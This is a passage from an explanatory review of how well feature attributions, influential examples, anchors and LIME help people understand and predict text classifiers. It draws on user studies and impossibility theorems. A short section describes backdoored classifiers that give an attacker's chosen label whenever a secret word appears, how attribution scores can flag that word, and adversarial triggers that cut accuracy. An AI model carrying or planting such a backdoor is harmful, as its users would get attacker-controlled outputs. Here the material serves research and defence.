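| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only the influential examples gave up early, which suggests that examples alone may not be enough to find individual words in texts as long as IMDb reviews. The comparison between integrated gradients and the combined method is much less certain. Each figure comes from nine people, and the random pairing could have given one method more of the easier planted words. The students also spent about two minutes longer with the combined method and tried more texts, so extra effort may explain part of its lead.

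Even with the best method, people missed more than half of the planted words, although they knew that planted words existed and could see misclassified reviews. A developer checking an ordinary classifier usually has neither advantage.

### When the test text doesn't contain the artifact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a "good" validation set. All 100 of their IMDb test reviews contained ratings, and HANS consists entirely of pairs with overlapping words. Someone who has collected texts that contain the artifact has already done much of the work of finding it.

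Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, and then explained predictions for images with and without the signal. When an image contained the tag, the highlights usually marked it, but highlights on images without the tag did not reliably reveal that the network relied on it. The highlights also often marked the tag even when the network ignored it.

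They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been told about possible planted signals gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, whether they saw highlights or influential training images. Those who saw influential images also gave the sound classifier a median of 3. Both kinds of explanation failed these participants, so seeing them together would probably not have helped much.

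Training-feature attribution may do better when the classifier makes a mistake because an artifact is missing. Bacha and George added a red square to training pictures of sheep but not to those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Highlights on one of these test pictures mostly marked the sheep, since there was no square to mark. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with squares, and the highlights there marked the square. In text, the same approach might explain why a classifier that relies on ratings mislabels a favourable review without a rating.

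Bacha and George also tested their highlights numerically. They kept the top 20% of pixels in an influential training image, blanked out the rest and trained for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. This is reasonable evidence that the highlights identify useful pixels, though a single step is a much weaker test than retraining. The developer still needs test images on which the shortcut fails.

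Other researchers have connected the two kinds of explanation more directly. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces an image classifier's last layer with one whose score is a sum over training images. Each term is a fixed coefficient times the similarity between a training image and the test image, so a standard attribution method can divide that similarity among the features of either image. Both sets of highlights then explain the same score. For language models, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each token of a training text by how much its probability differs between two updated copies of the model. In one example, the highest-scoring tokens included the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". Such examples are easy to read, but they don't show that changing the highlighted words would change the output.

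### Adding triggers to the comparison

Studies that include decision triggers mostly compare them with one other kind of explanation. Lopardo and Garreau found that anchors agree completely with LIME in the simplest case, a classifier that checks for a single word.

Universal triggers and word scores can agree simply because they compare the same two probabilities. Adding "bad" to "A warm and funny film" raises the toy classifier's probability of "negative" from 0.2 to 0.9. Leave-one-out on the new text deletes "bad" again and gives it a score of 0.7, the difference between the two. But in a review that already contains "mediocre", adding "bad" doesn't change the probability, so its score there is 0 even though it is still a trigger.

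*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) uses this agreement to defend classifiers that an attacker has trained to give a chosen label whenever a secret word appears. When the secret word changed a prediction, it received a higher score than the harmless words around it, so a filter could flag words with unusually high scores. This case favours word scores because one word overrides the rest of the text.

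Triggers also agree to some extent with the training data. Wallace and colleagues found that successful triggers in SNLI match words typical of a label, and the same match appears in a more practical task, detecting unfair clauses in terms of service. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) reports that triggers chosen only by counting words in the training data cut a classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 60%. Triggers from a gradient search worked better, so counting words finds some of the words that the classifier overreacts to, but not the most damaging ones.

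A trigger search also avoids part of the problem with test sets, because it inserts candidate words itself. It could have found a planted adjective in the IMDb reviews without anyone collecting reviews that included it. But it can't find a classifier's reliance on word overlap, so a developer still needs pairs like those in HANS to detect that.

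## Can people use an explanation to predict the classifier's other decisions?

People usually read an explanation of one prediction to learn what the classifier will do with other texts. A developer who sees "bad" highlighted in one review will expect the word to count against other reviews, and a customer whose message a filter blocked will look for wording that would get through. Researchers can test such expectations by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the classifier's labels for other texts. They call a model simulatable if people can predict its labels this way.

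### Guessing labels before and after seeing explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests that isolated the effect of the explanations themselves. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each test used either a sentiment classifier for film-review sentences, with 81% accuracy, or a network that predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. One of the two tasks had four steps:

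1. The student studies 16 examples with their correct labels and the classifier's labels.
2. The student puts the examples away and predicts the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the labels for the same new inputs again.

In the other task, students saw an input, the classifier's label for it and an edited version. They predicted the classifier's label for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

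The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students couldn't succeed by judging the sentiment themselves. They also had to answer every question. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted the classifier's output 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on personal records. The table shows the change afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records |
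|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Small edits that change the label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method reliably helped with the reviews, but the intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by task instead, the only significant change was a 9.5-point rise in accuracy from prototypes on edited inputs. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

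Hase and Bansal built a separate network that compares each review with 40 prototypes per label and copies the label of the closest one. Showing a student that prototype reveals part of how the network computes its answer. The prototypes are not influential training examples in the sense used so far, and the study didn't test influence scores.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. On reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, and anchors got 3.9. But higher ratings didn't predict correct answers. Hase and Bansal estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed a student's accuracy on edited reviews by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So developers probably can't learn whether an explanation helps users by asking whether they like it.

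In one of the failures, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled it negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The anchor was "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the edited sentence. LIME gave tiny weights to all five of its words, including the three that were replaced, and those weights gave no indication that the label would flip. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

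### Why the original anchors study looked better

Ribeiro and colleagues had reported far better results in their 2018 paper on anchors, but none of their tasks used a text classifier. Twenty-six students predicted the decisions of two classifiers that used personal records, one to predict income and the other to predict whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students also predicted a network's answers to questions about two photographs.

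Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table shows the share of answers that were correct, followed in brackets by the share of questions that students answered.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% (80%) | 68% (89%) | 100% (43%) |
| Rearrest | 83% (64%) | 98% (55%) | 98% (25%) |
| First photograph | 62% (40%) | 58% (72%) | 93% (32%) |
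| Second photograph | 68% (31%) | 76% (54%) | 99% (27%) |

Students with an anchor were almost always right when they answered, and they took between a third and two thirds as long per question as students with a LIME explanation. But they answered at most 43% of the questions. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives a rough percentage of all questions answered correctly. This was higher with LIME than with anchors in every task, with 61% versus 43% on income and 54% versus 24% on rearrest.

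If the students had guessed at random on the cases they skipped, with a one in two chance of being right, anchors would have led LIME by about 72% to 66% on income. On rearrest, LIME would have led by 77% to 62%, and students with no explanation, at 71%, would also have done better than those with anchors.

These rules probably explain most of the difference from Hase and Bansal's results. Their network for personal records had the same design as one in the anchors paper and used the same income data, yet anchors raised accuracy by only 5 points, which was not significant. Their participants had to answer every question, so they could not benefit from knowing when to abstain. Hase and Bansal also compared answers to the same questions before and after participants saw explanations, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used new random cases in each round for the personal records.

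Knowing when a rule doesn't apply helps someone who can set uncertain cases aside, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to predict how the classifier will handle every review. The anchors study also doesn't show that readers would recognise the exceptions to a rule in natural text, where an anchor's precision may be lower than the stated figure.

### Explanations as help with a decision

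Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied how people use a classifier's predictions to make their own decisions. They used hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written to deceive, which a linear classifier told apart with 87% accuracy. Each group of 80 online workers got a different kind of help, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

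| What workers saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6% |

Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing the predicted label or which label each word supported, helped workers only slightly. Showing similar training reviews without the predicted label made no significant difference. One worker noticed many instances of "my" and "I" in a deceptive training example and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Lai and Tan suspect that without such examples the highlights might not have helped at all.

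Most of the gain from adding highlights to the label came from workers agreeing with the classifier more often. Workers who saw both followed the label 78.7% of the time. If they had done so regardless of whether it was right, they would have been correct about 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so the highlights did little to help them spot the classifier's mistakes.

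When Lai and Tan highlighted random words, workers also followed the classifier's label more often, 73.4% of the time, which was significantly more than when they saw the label alone. They also followed it more often when told that the classifier was only 50% accurate than when given no accuracy figure. Greater trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has improved someone's understanding.

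*Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on image classifiers, describes an experiment in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

Written reasons may mislead people more than highlights do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, measured how often people decided wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Adding written reasoning significantly increased these errors, while highlighting passages had no notable effect.

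People still seem to prefer written reasons. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on the signs these people mentioned, such as missing personal detail. In a test, 166 participants rated these explanations higher than word highlights for clarity, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness.

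Naveed and colleagues point out that real and fake reviews use similar words, so highlights often mark statistical patterns that mean little to a reader. That is a fair criticism of highlights as a guide for shoppers. But their study measured ratings, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher-rated explanations are more useful. An explanation built around what people already believe may also hide a classifier's odd behavior, which a developer needs to find.

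Some readers can't make out the highlighted words. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, used software to read the words back from images of standard SHAP and LIME charts in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. Between 82% and 98% of the characters came out wrong because the plotting software reversed the text or broke joined letters apart. The scores behind the charts were correct. A June–July 2026 update to the plotting software repaired the default charts for Arabic and Persian but broke a workaround many developers had adopted.

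### Replacing the people with a language model

Tests with people are slow, so some researchers now have a language model do the predicting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how another model would answer the second of two questions about the same passage. GPT-5-mini first saw only that model's answer to the first question, and then also an explanation of that answer. The table shows how much adding the explanation increased the share of predictions that matched exactly, in percentage points, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

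| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The first row is consistent with the weak results people got with word highlights. The last row is harder to interpret. Llama's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also raised accuracy at predicting the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and the questions rather than anything specific to Llama.

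A language model may also answer without using the explanation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises as a problem with this whole approach. These results can suggest which formats to test on people, but they don't show what people would learn.

### What an explanation can rule out

When people fail to predict a classifier, they may have missed something in the explanation, or the explanation may not have contained what they needed. Günther and colleagues study the second possibility with proofs. Their definition of an informative explanation compares what a reader could conclude with and without it:

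1. Start with the set of all models that the reader considers possible.
2. Keep only the models that give the observed prediction for the input x. Call this set P.
3. From P, keep only the models that would also get the same explanation. Call this set E.
4. Draw a random sample S of other inputs, and compare the outputs that the models in P and in E could give on S.

The explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, some combination of outputs on S is possible for a model in P but not for any model in E. This condition is easy to meet, because the explanation only has to narrow the options in a tiny region around x. If an explanation fails it, the reader can draw no firm conclusion about any such sample.

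A gradient lets a reader predict a model's other outputs if the reader knows that the model is linear. Suppose a model takes one number x between 0 and 1, its output at x = 0.5 is 0.6, and its gradient there is 0.4. Only one straight line fits, so the output at x = 1 must be 0.8.

Now suppose the reader knows only that the model is smooth and stays within 0.001 of some straight line. The following model also has an output of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.4 at x = 0.5:

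f(x) = 0.6 − 0.1(x − 0.5) + 0.0005 · sin(1000(x − 0.5))

The function's output at x = 1 is about 0.55. The ripple is too small to notice in the output, but it adds 0.5 to the gradient and makes a falling line appear to rise. Günther and colleagues prove that, for any finite sample, someone can fit a ripple into a gap around x that contains none of the sampled inputs, so the gradient rules out no outputs on that sample. A ripple like this could also mislead a reader when nobody intends to deceive.

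The other methods fail for similar reasons when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. An anchor with a precision of 0.97 allows exceptions in 3% of cases, and in a deep enough tree those exceptions could include whichever inputs the reader asks about. Limiting the tree's depth makes both anchors and SHAP informative, because the tree then has too few branches for such exceptions. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even without a limit. Where a method fails, collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the proofs hold for any finite number of them.

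These results all apply to tables of numbers, and Günther and colleagues leave text to future work. This matters particularly for SHAP, because their proof changes the model only at inputs that share no feature value with the explained one. If a review's features are the presence or absence of words, almost any other review shares some of their values, such as the absence of "masterpiece", so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

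### The same scores for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from a specific question, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. It is linear if a feature's score doesn't depend on the other features when the features don't interact.

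The theorem considers any rule for answering the question from the feature's score alone:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a change such as a falling output, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the output isn't falling. If the rule's sensitivity is 0.8, its specificity is at most 0.2, which is no better than flipping a weighted coin and ignoring the model.

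Suppose a model has a single feature, and its output is 0.2 when the feature is at its baseline of 0 and 0.9 at its actual value of 1. Completeness requires a score of 0.7, the difference between the two outputs. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at 1 or peaked when the feature was 0.8 and has started to fall.

The theorem needs features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. But the toy classifier has a similar problem. A stricter classifier could give "negative" a probability of 0.9 only if a review contains both "mediocre" and "bad", and 0.2 otherwise. For the toy review, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each of these words 0.35 under both classifiers. A reader who has only these scores can't tell whether a review with "bad" alone would get 0.9 or 0.2.

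Simpler methods do distinguish the two rules. Leave-one-out and the plain gradient give each word 0 under the original rule and 0.7 under the stricter one, and the anchor grows from one word to two. But leave-one-out can't distinguish the original rule from a classifier that labels every text "negative", because it would give zeros for both.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether networks trained on real data behave better than the worst case. They used five tabular datasets and three image collections, but no text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

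They also prove that a gradient can reliably show whether a small enough change affects the output. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result because how small the change must be depends on the model. A reader who doesn't know how quickly the gradient can change doesn't know for how large a change they can trust it.

### Checking the guess instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. For ten numerical features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that react to a 5% change, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. Words are easier to test because ten words that are each present or absent have only 1,024 combinations, and running the model on all of them gives an exact answer for that text.

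Günther and colleagues still accept local explanations as a rough guide for exploring data and debugging code. A developer who sees "bad" highlighted can write ten reviews that use the word in different ways and run the classifier on them. The students who searched for planted words in film reviews could test their guesses the same way.

A developer misled by a highlight loses a few minutes, because they can run the model again to check it. But someone who was refused a loan usually can't rerun the bank's model, so they need an explanation they can draw conclusions from without testing it.
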